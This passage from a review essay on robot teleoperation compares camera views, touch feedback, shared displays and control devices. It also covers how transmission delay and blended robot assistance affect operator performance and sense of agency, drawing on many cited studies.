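Fang and colleagues then removed one feature of SPOT at a time. The two-object task took 9.8 seconds with the full system, 14.0 without separate pictures for the two eyes, and 14.1 without the wide view. Steadying the picture made little difference there, but it mattered most when the robot had to turn and walk to the switch, which took 11.5 seconds with it and 18.4 without. A steady picture is more pleasant to watch, but it may hide from operators that the robot is swaying. The researchers did not test whether operators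 with the steady picture knew less about the robot's balance.

Experience also mattered. The three experienced operators fetched the object at the side in 6.6 seconds from outside and 6.8 with SPOT, while the novices took 10.3 and 7.7. Part of SPOT's advantage may therefore be that beginners can do without a skill that experienced operators have already learned.

Other research has favoured views from outside the robot. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field evaluation of remote driving with full-size vehicles, describes earlier studies as consistently showing that third-person views beat first-person ones, especially when they include 3D laser measurements and a model of the vehicle. Most of those tests used miniature vehicles and unlimited bandwidth. The conflict with Fang's results is partly explained by the different tasks. A driver mainly needs to see how close each side of the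 vehicle is to an obstacle, and a model of the vehicle placed among measured obstacles shows this. Someone reaching for a switch needs to judge a few centimetres in front of the gripper, which is hard to do with a view from across the room.

Operators can also switch between views. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), 24 pairs worked in virtual reality, with one partner remotely controlling extra robotic limbs attached to the other's body. An outside view made navigation more efficient and reduced errors, while a steadied view from the partner's position better supported the feeling of being in the body. The study recommends the steadied view for fine adjustments with the hands and the outside view for moving about and placing objects.

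After every switch, however, the operator has to find the robot and its surroundings again in the new picture. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues, 2026), 17 people guided a four-legged robot through a maze of foam walls while photographing symbols on the walls. The robot carried a fixed body camera and a second camera that could pan and tilt. Participants steered the robot either with joysticks or by walking on a treadmill that moves in all directions, and aimed the second camera either with a joystick or by turning their heads. Each person completed three trials with each of the four combinations.

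Participants were fastest when they drove with a joystick and aimed the camera with their heads, taking 178 seconds per trial with 2.8 wall contacts. When they used joysticks for both, they took 258 seconds with 6.1 wall contacts. They also switched between cameras about six times per trial when they aimed the camera with a joystick, but fewer than two times when they aimed it with their heads. Participants rated their feeling of being present highest when they walked on the treadmill with head-guided viewing, but they took 214 seconds with 5.0 wall contacts.

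Part of this advantage may come from an awkward baseline. When joysticks controlled everything, participants had to press a button to switch between steering the robot and steering the camera, which another layout might have avoided. Differences in how people used the cameras statistically accounted for about a third of the effect on time, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

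### Touch

Force feedback through a handle can make the loop between hand and robot unstable when the signal is delayed or the robot hits something hard. Signals to the skin avoid that problem because they don't move the hand.

du Pasquier, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction*, put small air pouches on the fingers of a robot gripper and matching pouches on the operator's thumb and index finger. When the gripper squeezes something, the pressure in its pouches rises and the operator's pouches inflate. In a test with 19 people who moved a small soft bag from one place to another, this feedback reduced the pressure on the bag by 19% when they could see the scene directly, by 23% when an obstacle blocked their view and by 7% when they had only the robot's camera. They also worked 22% faster with the direct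 view and 26% faster with the camera, but hardly any faster behind the obstacle.

In a separate test with 25 people, the pouches conveyed stiffness much better than weight. Participants ordered three cubes by stiffness correctly 97% of the time by hand and 91% through the gripper. With blocks of 150, 300 and 450 grams, accuracy dropped from 100% by hand to 54% through the robot. The researchers attribute this drop to the greater mental and motor demands of lifting each block by remote control. Another cause may be that the pouches reproduce how hard the gripper squeezes, which depends partly on the operator, rather than how strongly the block pulls downward. The nuclear operators who confused a light block with a medium one had full force feedback, so weight seems hard to judge remotely even with that feedback.

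A simpler approach is to signal to the operator only that contact has occurred. Graves and colleagues had 16 pairs of people use two humanoids to lift a plastic crate together, turn it over and put it down. Of the 32 people, 27 were new to operating robots. When a robot's finger touched the crate, a glove could buzz on the operator's matching finger, or the headset could play a note whose pitch identified the finger. Each pair tried video alone, video with buzzing, video with notes, and video with both.

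All 32 operators ranked the vibration above the sound, and 18 ranked video with vibration as the most effective of the four arrangements. Yet the researchers detected no difference in completion time, failures, workload or how aware people felt of their partner. The experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of about 45% in completion time, so it may have missed a useful improvement. Practice mattered more than any signal. In the harder half of the task, pairs roughly halved their time over the session, as one would expect of beginners.

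Operators often like touch feedback more than their results justify. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) tested vibration hardware costing under $10 per hand with nine people, who consistently gave it better ratings although the objective results were mixed. The paper's plausible explanation for the mixed results is that a buzz confirming contact can save a second attempt at a simple grasp, but in a long task the operator spends a little time on every buzz. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026), changing the type of feedback made no significant difference to how many cubes people moved or broke. Together, the results best support using touch signals for holding something gently.

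### One display for several operators

None of these experiments paused the work to ask what the operators knew, but Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) did in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*. Eight pairs worked in a simulation of an Austrian nuclear power plant. In each pair, one person flew a drone with a radiation sensor and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find a radiation source, shut it off with a valve, and bring a rescue dummy to safety. The study compared a shared display, which combined both robots' cameras with three fixed cameras in the plant, with separate displays, which showed each operator only the picture from their own robot.

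| | Same room, shared display | Different rooms, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on awareness | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Mission time | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Words spoken per trial | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |

In this simulation, operators with the shared display knew more and worked faster. They also talked less, whereas in the rescue exercise the more aware operators talked more. The two findings are compatible, because talking can make up for not seeing the same picture. Pairs with separate displays had to describe what they saw, and they asked for clarification more often.

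The display did not significantly lower workload, which depended mainly on whether the partners sat together. The experiment also cannot show that sharing itself raised awareness, because operators with the shared display had three extra cameras and might have known more even if each had watched the same pictures alone. A fourth arrangement, with all five pictures on a separate screen for each person, would have helped to settle this. The 16 participants were students, not professional operators, and they could turn the valve or pick up the dummy with a single click.

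### Faster work without better understanding

The control device matters as much as the picture, and how well a device works depends on the movement a job requires. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, Aoki and Itadera (2026) had 23 people use a robot arm to push buttons and turn knobs for three minutes at a time. They controlled it either with a virtual-reality controller, which makes the gripper follow the hand, or with a 3D mouse, a small knob on the desk that moves the gripper for as long as the user pushes or twists it.

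Participants pushed more buttons with the VR controller, because reaching for a button with the robot was like reaching for it by hand. They turned more knobs with the 3D mouse, because a slight, steady twist kept the gripper rotating. With the controller, they had to keep turning their wrist back and starting again, which made it easy to drift off the knob's axis. The mouse also made turning knobs less demanding overall. For pushing buttons, the workload was about equal, though the controller took more physical effort and the mouse caused more frustration. An operator who has to press a switch and then open a valve could use both devices.

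Neither device gave the operators any more information about the robot. They completed more operations because their hand movements suited the gripper's movements, which is a benefit but not evidence that they understood the scene better. Counting successes can also mislead in other ways. Two participants rubbed the side of a knob without turning it the required half turn, which raised their scores, so the researchers left them out of that analysis.

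*Remote Surfaces at Your Fingertips* (2026) compared a touchscreen that gave tactile feedback with one that showed forces visually. The 21 participants responded about 15% faster to the tactile signal (395 milliseconds versus 467), but they did not follow a path more accurately. A faster response is useful in an emergency, though the operator still has to understand what the signal means.

The same caution applies to the large gains from better views. Zaman's participants photographed about 99% of the symbols whichever controls they used, so this measure could not show who understood the maze best. Asking them to draw the route from memory, or to point towards the exit from the middle of the maze, would have been a better test. Fang and colleagues could have blanked the display and asked where the dropped object lay. SPOT probably helped people keep track of objects, since they recovered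 dropped ones sooner, but a person can also recover an object quickly by glancing around at the right moment and then forget where it was.

### Whether designers neglect the operator

Rea and Seo (2022), in *Still Not Solved*, argue that teleoperation has remained difficult partly because researchers keep trying to solve human problems with more technology. An operator who can't see enough gets another camera, but having another picture to watch may leave them no better informed. Most modern interfaces also assume extensive training, so designers accept crowded screens and complicated controls. Rea and Seo call a user evaluation after development "only the beginning". They want designers to involve ordinary users from the start and to study everyday jobs, such as inspection or help at home, where nobody can rely on expert skill.

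They acknowledge that user-centred research exists and call their survey informal. They don't report how many projects fall on each side, so their claim that technology-driven work predominates rests on their judgement.

The studies from 2026 only partly support Rea and Seo's criticism. Graves, du Pasquier and Fang, each with colleagues, present a new device or display and then test it with volunteers, which is the pattern Rea and Seo criticise. Zaman and colleagues, and Aoki and Itadera, start from what the operator has to do and compare ways of doing it. *One Body, Two Minds* began with a preliminary study of ten people before its designers chose the views. Kenan and colleagues based their display on requirements from people who work in the nuclear sector, but tested it on students.

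The demolition study comes closest to what Rea and Seo recommend. Rodrigues and colleagues used advice from demolition professionals to design an enhanced interface, then tested it with construction workers. Besides the ordinary camera views, it had a bird's-eye picture, laser maps of the surroundings, cameras on the robot's stabilising legs, and distance warnings that vibrated through the operator's chair. Five workers used it and five used the standard interface. None had operated a robot remotely before, and seven of the ten had no demolition experience.

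The workers liked the added feedback, but some ignored the laser maps and leg cameras, and some found it hard to follow several screens at once. People in both groups said there could be too many screens and depth was still hard to judge. Both interfaces scored close to average for usability. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the groups were too small, and the pilot therefore cannot show that either interface was better.

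Asking users first did not prevent the overload that Rea and Seo warn about. People may reasonably ask for every sense they normally use on a demolition site, and only discover while driving that they can't attend to them all. The pilot was useful because the researchers changed the design afterwards. They moved the outside views and the view of the tool, which workers had found more important, to the top screen, and merged the contents of an extra laptop into the central one. They also replaced the headphones, which had carried the sound of the site so well that workers struggled to hear safety instructions from the people beside them.

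## Delay between command, action and picture

Even an excellent view reaches the operator late, and the operator's response then takes time to reach the robot. Both lags are part of the round-trip delay. The table splits this delay into seven parts, with invented times that add up to 0.3 seconds.

| Part | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The control device registers the operator's movement | 10 ms |
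| Uplink | The network carries the command to the robot | 40 ms |
| Robot response | Motors, steering or brakes act on the command | 80 ms |
| Camera | The camera captures the next frame | 30 ms |
| Encoding | A computer on the robot compresses the video | 40 ms |
| Downlink | The network carries the video back | 60 ms |
| Display | The operator's computer decodes and shows the frame | 40 ms |

Delay from sources other than the network can be large. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, note that a computer drawing ten frames a second and showing each one only when it is complete adds at least 100 milliseconds.

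### Driving by an old picture

In this example the picture is 170 milliseconds old when it appears, and a command takes effect 130 milliseconds after the operator gives it. A remotely driven car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is therefore already 2.4 metres beyond the position on the screen, and it travels another 1.8 metres before it responds to a command. The command takes effect about 4.2 metres beyond the position the operator saw when giving it.

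If a pedestrian steps out, the operator sees it late, and the brake command then takes time to reach the car. Even if both react equally fast, a remote driver needs up to 4.2 metres more to stop than a driver in the car. At 30 km/h the extra distance falls to 2.5 metres, because the car travels less far during the same delay.

### Moving, waiting and checking

Distance makes some delays unavoidable. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot* gives a delay of half a second to two seconds for a robot in Earth orbit controlled from the ground through relay satellites, and five to six seconds for the Moon.

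With delays this long, people stop steering continuously. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a short movement, held still until the picture caught up, checked the result and moved again.

Ferrell's device could only slide in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, used an arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Three students watched the arm on a television as they used it to stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another, and lower a plate with a hole in it onto a peg. To delay the picture, Black recorded it on one machine and ran the same tape through a second machine, which played it 3.5 seconds later. All three students moved, then waited to see the result before moving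 again, though nobody had suggested it.

The cost of this strategy is a simple sum over the waits:

T = T0 + (d + r1) + (d + r2) + … + (d + rn)

Here T0 is the time the task takes without delay, d is the delay, n is the number of waits, and each r is the time the operator needs to see that the picture has settled and start again. Black found that each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay. Suppose that placing a peg takes 5 seconds without delay, and that with a 3.5-second delay the operator waits 12 times and loses an extra 0.3 seconds each time. The task then takes 5 + 12 × 3.8, or about 51 seconds. Black's students also took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it, but a different delay would have given a different factor.

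More precise work requires more waits. The students crossed open space in a few large movements but needed many small ones to line up a peg, so positioning took up a larger share of the time when the picture was delayed. Black also expected a tighter fit to add more time under delay. The plate task matched this expectation, but in the peg task the delay seemed to make the difference between a loose and a tight hole less clear. With only three participants, either result could reflect one person's habits.

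The delay also made it harder for the students to judge depth and to tell why the arm was stuck. Without the delay, they judged depth by moving the arm quickly back and forth around the target and watching how the picture changed. They couldn't do this when each change took 3.5 seconds to appear, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Sometimes they pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could only move upwards. They couldn't feel the pressure, and they sometimes needed several rounds of moving and waiting to work out why the arm was stuck.

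Even waiting took effort, because the students had to hold the control still and their breathing could make it drift. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in place during the wait.

With shorter delays, people tend to keep moving but slow down. In an experiment on remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants began pausing between movements when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. This kept their movements accurate but took longer. When the researchers set a pace that prevented the pauses, accuracy dropped substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some participants could not finish within the 90-second limit.

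### The cost of a short delay

Delays too short for waiting still slow people down, and by more than the delay itself. Paul Fitts, who also described the stages of learning a skill, showed in 1954 that the time needed to reach a target depends on how far away and how small it is. MacKenzie and Ware use a version of his law in which the difficulty of a movement, in bits, is

ID = log2(A/W + 1)

where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. One explanation is that people reach a target in a series of corrections, each of which narrows down the remaining space. If each correction relies on the picture, a late picture should add its delay to each one, so the delay should be multiplied by the difficulty.

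MacKenzie and Ware tested this with eight people who moved a cursor to targets with a mouse, while the screen responded 8, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds late. Between the shortest and the longest lag, the average time rose from 911 to 1,493 milliseconds and the error rate from 3.6% to 11.3%. Their equation for the time, in milliseconds, is

MT = 230 + (169 + LAG) × ID

For a target 1 cm wide and 15 cm away, A/W + 1 is 16, so the difficulty is 4 bits. Without lag, the movement takes 230 + 169 × 4 = 906 milliseconds. With a lag of 200 milliseconds, it takes 230 + 369 × 4 = 1,706 milliseconds, so the lag adds 800 milliseconds, four times its own length. For a target as wide as it is far away, the difficulty is 1 bit and the same lag adds only 200 milliseconds.

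The equation explains 93.5% of the variation in the average times, compared with 89.8% for a version that adds a fixed time for lag. The advantage is modest, but other experiments show the same pattern. Ware and Balakrishnan found in *Reaching for objects in VR displays* that a lag in tracking the hand multiplied the difficulty of reaching in three dimensions, whereas a lag in tracking the head mattered little. In Ferrell's experiment, the number of waits also rose in proportion to a similar measure, the logarithm of the distance divided by the permitted error. In both cases, each correction adds one delay to the task.

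The equation is least reliable for long delays and difficult targets. MacKenzie and Ware illustrate it with a lag of 500 milliseconds and a difficulty of 7 bits, and give a time of 5.9 seconds, although the equation yields 4.9. Both the lag and the difficulty are outside the range they tested.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while the commands arrived up to 500 milliseconds late, in steps of 100. People first drove significantly more slowly and strayed significantly further from the route when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Electrical activity on the scalp, in patterns that other studies link to mental effort, first changed significantly when the delay rose from 100 to 200 milliseconds and no longer differed between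 400 and 500.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that an operator may be working harder before the driving gets visibly worse. The researchers also conclude that people begin to perceive a delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds, reach the limit of their mental resources at about 400, and should not have to work with more than that. But they did not ask participants whether they had noticed the delay, so the brain signals may show effort without awareness. With ten participants, the lack of a significant difference between the last two delay steps does not establish a limit.

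### When the delay varies

Operators can learn to allow for a constant delay. If the delay is always 0.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres before the driver sees the effect of a command. If the delay varies between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds with the same average, the distance ranges from 2.8 to 11.1 metres, and the driver can't tell what it is at any given moment.

Variation in the delay also makes the picture ambiguous. If the robot on the screen hasn't moved, the command may be late or the robot may be stuck. An operator who assumes the command was lost and repeats it may move the robot twice as far as intended. Under a move-and-wait strategy, the operator has to wait out the longest likely delay after every movement, even though most delays are shorter.

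*Effect of variable transmission delays with a prediction cue on operator performance* reports a test in which 12 operators docked a simulated spacecraft. The delay always averaged 2.5 seconds and was either constant or varied by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 second in each direction. The more it varied, the more fuel the operators used and the harder they found the task. For remote driving, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which people coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. It gives this as a reason to use radio links built for vehicles, whose delays are more predictable than those of mobile networks.

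Software can also even out the delay by holding back frames that arrive early. The operator then sees a steady picture, but it is always about as old as the slowest frames. This may suit someone who moves and waits but not someone driving in traffic.

### How delay feels to the operator

Delay also weakens the operator's sense of agency. An operator who pushes the control stick twice because nothing seemed to happen may mistake the robot's second movement for a fault.

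Du, Vann and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays*, tried to restore the link between action and effect without shortening the delay. In their virtual-reality system, a physics simulation produces sensations such as weight, texture and impact in the operator's hand controller. The simulation can run on the operator's own computer, so operators can feel a contact before the delayed picture shows it. In an experiment with 41 people, altered touch signals shortened the task and made the visual delay seem less severe. Immediate signals in particular reduced mental load and frustration and increased confidence.

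The gain in speed is useful, but the gain in confidence should be treated with caution because simulated contact is based on what should be happening at the robot. If the object has moved, the operator feels a grip that the robot doesn't have. Du and colleagues aimed to change how operators experience the delay, not to help them notice such a mismatch.

*From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) examined how distance affects people's impressions of a robot. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, 24 people used a handheld controller to move a bottle 40 cm, once with a robot in the same room and once with a robot in Japan, about 10,000 km away. They watched both robots on a screen. The delay to Japan averaged about one second and was sometimes longer.

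Most ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Participants rated the local robot 2.5 and the distant one 3.13 on a scale from 1 (responsive) to 7 (unresponsive). Usability was 63 out of 100 for the local robot and 58 for the distant one, and workload was low for both. Only the competence rating differed significantly, at 4.87 against 4.46 out of 7. Capy and colleagues conclude that long-distance control may be a viable alternative to local control.

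Their completion figures are less encouraging, as 96% of participants finished the task with the local robot but 75% did with the distant one. Capy and colleagues report these numbers only for information, since they were studying perception. In a group of 24 the gap is about five people, which could be chance. It could also come from the equipment, because the two robots were different models and one gripped its bottle from the side while the other gripped from above. The experiment therefore can't show whether the delay made people fail or whether distance is harmless. It is another case in which people's ratings are a poor guide to how well the work went.

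### Predictive displays

Engineers can also show the operator a prediction of the robot's movement before it appears in the delayed video. *Review of Teleoperator Research*, a NASA record, describes the basic method. The operator's control signals go to the distant robot arm and, at the same time, to a computer model of it. The model responds at once, and the display draws it as a line figure over the delayed video. The operator moves the figure to the target without waiting, and the real arm follows a few seconds later.

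For the car at 50 km/h, the software would start from its position and speed in the latest frame and apply the commands the operator has sent since then. It could draw an outline 2.4 metres ahead of the car's position in the picture to show where the car is now, or 4.2 metres ahead to show where it will be when the next command takes effect. The operator would then not have to estimate these positions mentally.

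A good prediction reduces the number of waits, n, because the operator can make several corrections on the model before checking the real picture. Noyes and Sheridan reported in 1984 that predictive displays cut the time for simple manipulation tasks by more than 70%.

*Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on remote control of autonomous vehicles, presents a display called the Predictive Corridor. It shows the remote driver the car's predicted position and the area the car would still travel through if the network failed. A driver who sees that this area reaches into a crossing can slow down beforehand.

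A predicted image is accurate only if the model behind it is accurate. If a driver brakes on ice but the model is set for a dry road, the predicted outline of the car slows immediately while the real car slides on, and the screen doesn't show the error until the delayed picture arrives. With a delay of 0.3 seconds the error shows up quickly, but with 3.5 seconds an operator can base several more commands on it. The model may also leave out the surroundings, in which case the display can show a gripper closing around the place where a peg used to be.

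The delayed video lets the operator check for such errors if the display keeps each prediction and compares it with the frame that shows the same moment. If the robot keeps missing its predicted position, the operator learns that something is slipping, blocked or broken. A display that hides the delayed video behind a convincing model would remove this evidence.

Operators may also ignore a prediction they don't trust. In the docking experiment, half of the conditions included an approximate prediction, which did not significantly help. The proposed explanation is that the task was too easy for a prediction to matter, or that the operators lacked confidence in a prediction that was not completely accurate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and any operators who distrusted the prediction may have been right to be cautious.

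### Whether people are now the bottleneck

Varga and Haidegger support their claim that the operator now sets the limit by comparing the delays different jobs can tolerate with those of mobile networks. Remote surgery ideally needs a delay below 200 milliseconds but can accept 300, while care robots can tolerate 500. Precise industrial work needs less than 50. Typical delays are 50 to 150 milliseconds on 4G networks and 10 to 50 on 5G. For many tasks, they expect no direct perceptual benefit from reducing the delay below about 40 milliseconds.

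MacKenzie and Ware's measurements support the last point. Raising the lag from 8 milliseconds to 25 slowed people by under 3%, but raising it from 8 to 75 slowed them by 16%. On a very good link, the remaining differences between operators therefore probably come mostly from skill and the display.

A fast network, however, doesn't guarantee a short round trip. In the example at the start, the network accounts for 100 of the 300 milliseconds. An instant network would cut the distance the car travels during the delay from 4.2 metres to 2.8. The remaining delay comes from the camera, the video software, the screen and the car. In the Canada-to-Japan experiment, the delay was about a second, although light in a fibre-optic cable needs only about 0.1 seconds to travel 10,000 km and back. The researchers sent the video through an ordinary video-call program and relayed the commands through a server,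 which may explain much of the difference.

Averages also hide a connection's worst moments. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites measurements on commercial 5G networks showing how much the slowest transmissions vary. Its own lane-keeping test, unlike most earlier research, did not centre on a human operator. Late pictures still degraded performance, so delay can worsen steering even without human limits.

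Varga and Haidegger acknowledge some of this. They say that 5G meets the requirements under favourable conditions. They count the slowest transmissions in driving, the stability of force feedback in surgery, and the operator's awareness and skill among the current bottlenecks. Their trial never made the connection worse, so it could not show that experience matters more than delay.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions on real roads in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. The study recommends targeted training, and also improvements to the system because latency and the lack of physical feedback affect how remote drivers perceive and control the car. An intervention attributed to the remote driver may therefore have started with delayed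 video.

Fitts's law with lag multiplies the network's delay by the difficulty of the operator's movement, so reducing either one saves time. In the earlier example of a 4-bit target and a 200-millisecond lag, halving the lag saves 400 milliseconds. A control that automatically takes over the last part of the alignment and leaves the operator a 2-bit movement saves the same 400 milliseconds, plus the time that an easier movement would save even without lag. An engineer who can't shorten the delay, as with a robot in orbit, can still reduce the number of corrections that depend on the late picture. To find out which remedy matters more for a given job, researchers would have to vary the delay, the interface and the operators' training in the same experiment.

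## Robots that adjust the operator's commands

A controller that completes the last part of an alignment saves time, but the operator's hand then no longer fully determines how the arm moves. Robotics researchers often call this "shared autonomy".

### From a push on the stick to a blended movement

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that infers the operator's goal, computes its own command, and blends that command with the operator's. Participants used a joystick or a force-feedback handle to make a robot arm grasp one of three pieces of stationery on a desk.

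Suppose the only possible goals are a pen and a stapler, and the software starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The operator then pushes the stick in a direction that is three times as likely if they want the pen as if they want the stapler. This raises the pen's probability to 75%, and a second such push raises it to 90%. The software calculates its confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

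The software then calculates a movement of its own. In Chen's system, a separately trained program for each object proposes a movement, and the software averages the proposals, weighting each by the probability that its object is the operator's goal. This works well once one goal is much more likely than the others. If the pen and the stapler are equally likely and lie on opposite sides, the average leads into the space between them.

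The blend itself is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

Here α is the robot's share of the command. At 0 the operator controls everything, and at 1 the robot does. Many systems raise α as their confidence grows. If the operator commands a 10-degree left turn, the robot's software commands a 4-degree right turn, and α is 0.5, the vehicle turns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 degrees left.

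### One movement with several possible causes

The operator in this example knows they steered 10 degrees left and sees the vehicle turn 3 degrees left on the screen. That gives them one equation with two unknowns, α and the robot's command. The vehicle would also turn 3 degrees left if α were 0.7 and the software steered straight ahead, or if α were 0.25 and the software steered 18 degrees right. The same turn would happen with no assistance if a steering fault let through only 30% of each command.

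A display of α would let the operator calculate that the robot's command was 4 degrees to the right, but it wouldn't explain why. The software may have detected a post on the left, or it may have the wrong goal.

An operator who wants the full 10 degrees can get them by steering 24 degrees left, since 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 4 = 10. The experiments with distorted cursors and virtual arms showed that people compensate like this without noticing. But if the software's confidence then falls and α drops to 0, the vehicle turns 24 degrees.

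Designers can make it clear whose command a robot is following by letting only one party steer at a time, instead of blending the operator's commands with the robot's. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared blending with a simpler method, in which a simulated telepresence robot drives itself until the operator presses a button and takes over. The two methods led to similar outcomes.

### Two ways to measure the sense of agency

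Most researchers measure the sense of agency by asking participants about it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), participants rated four statements from 1 to 5, including "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw".

The other measure uses people's estimates of the time between an action and its effect. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when someone else moved their hand, a tendency psychologists call intentional binding. Suppose a lamp lights 200 milliseconds after a button press, and people judge the gap to be 150 milliseconds after their own presses but 190 after forced ones. The 40-millisecond difference indicates a sense of agency without requiring people to describe it.

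In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) measured both participants' sense of having caused an event and their judgment of the delay before it on every trial. Participants in virtual reality switched on a lightbulb by pressing a button, or an experimenter pressed the participant's finger onto it. The bulb lit 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the virtual hands stayed still. Participants rated themselves as the cause clearly more often after their own presses, but they showed no binding, meaning they did not judge the delay as shorter after those presses. At the two longer delays, they judged it as shorter after the forced presses.

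In the second experiment, with 35 other people, the virtual hands moved with the real ones. The ratings showed the same pattern as before. This time binding appeared, but only at the 200-millisecond delay. At that delay, people with stronger binding also gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48). The two measures were unrelated at the other delays.

The usual explanation is that people's ratings depend on what they know, while their judgments of the interval depend more on whether the result they sense matches their movement. Participants knew they had pressed the button, whatever the virtual hands did. The moving hands may not fully explain the difference, because the second group had also practised in front of a virtual mirror and gave their answers in a different way.

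Ratings of control can also fall without the person knowing why. *Sense of Agency and Skills Learning in Virtual-Mediated Environment* (Cesari, D'Aversa and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 studies with 428 participants in total. In one study, touch signals from a robot arrived 15 or 65 milliseconds late, and people felt less in control even when they had not detected the delay. Most of the 15 studies had a high risk of bias because they lacked proper blinding.

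An operator's rating doesn't measure how much the robot contributed. Operators may give a low rating just because they know assistance is on, or take credit for the robot's work if they haven't been told about the assistance.

### Help that costs agency and help that adds to it

Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer a robot arm to a small can with a joystick. The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, but α, which was set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, determined how much the software influenced its direction. Ratings of agency fell as α increased, even though the software knew in advance which object the participant was to grasp and so never aimed its help at the wrong one. Paths to the can also became shorter, so across all trials a higher sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52).

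Participants also performed pairs of grasps and judged which grasp in each pair had involved more assistance. When α differed by 0.1, most thought the two were equal. When it differed by 0.2 or more, more people were right than wrong. The experiment did not test gradual changes within one movement, but if the result holds for them, most operators would miss a rise in α from 0.5 to 0.6. In the steering example, that rise would reduce the turn from 3 degrees to 1.6.

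In a second part, people set the level of assistance, α, themselves with a dial. They chose no assistance in only 4.7% of 192 trials and nearly full assistance in about 20%. In over half of the trials, the average α was around 0.5, where the dial started, and in two thirds, people didn't touch the dial after the trial had begun. Losing some sense of agency evidently didn't make people reject help, but the loss may matter more over weeks of use. In a three-week study cited by Collier and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries needed much less effort when a robot arm worked by itself but were on average more satisfied when they controlled it.

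Assistance can also raise operators' sense of agency. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, summarise earlier experiments in which people controlled something that responded with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. When software improved their performance, they felt more in control, even if they knew about the help. This is probably because people who can't match each movement to its effect judge their control by the outcome, so a good outcome feels like their own doing. When people already have firm control, better performance doesn't seem to make them feel more in control.

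Teleoperation often involves delay, so an operator on a poor link may belong to the first group. The robot's help could then make the operator feel more in control while reducing their actual control. For someone who has to decide whether to trust the robot's next movement, that is worse than rating their control as low.

### The prosthesis that closed by itself

Some prosthetic hands have no motor. The wearer closes the gripper by moving the opposite shoulder, which pulls a cable, and feels the grip through the same cable. Davis and colleagues wanted to know whether a robotic reflex could stop a slipping object without taking away the wearer's sense of agency. They proposed delaying the reflex until about when the wearer would react anyway.

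Twenty people without limb differences used a desktop simulator with a shoulder harness. They held a virtual object lightly and had to stop it when it began to slip at an unpredictable moment. An automatic reflex closed the gripper by 8 millimetres, enough to stop the object without the person's help. The delay between the slip and the reflex ranged from 0 to 600 milliseconds in steps of 100. Each person did 20 trials with each delay and 20 without the reflex, and rated four statements about agency after each set.

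| | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical reaction time without help | 380 ms |
| Slip distance saved, reflex at once | 25.0 cm |
| Slip distance saved, reflex after 500 ms | 2.5 cm |
| Slip distance saved, reflex after 600 ms | no significant gain |
| Delays with the highest average agency ratings among assisted trials | 400 and 500 ms |

Every form of assistance was rated lower for agency than no assistance, whatever the delay. The researchers didn't test whether the ratings at 400 and 500 milliseconds were reliably higher than at the other delays. Ratings rose as the reflex moved closer to each person's own reaction time (a correlation of 0.63) and seemed to fall again after that point, though the fall could be chance. A reflex delayed long enough to feel natural had lost nine tenths of its benefit. For a wearer holding an egg in the gripper, preventing 25 centimetres of slip matters more than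 how natural the reflex feels.

People mostly knew the reflex was there because they felt it through the cable, but they were less accurate about what it did. They rated their performance as improved at every delay, including 600 milliseconds, where it wasn't. At that delay, several also said the robot reacted to their own movement. The reflex always started a fixed time after the slip, whatever the person did, but most people had begun to close the gripper by then, so it looked like a response. An assistant that acts just after the person can feel cooperative and leave them with a wrong mental model of how it works.

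### When the robot feels like part of the body

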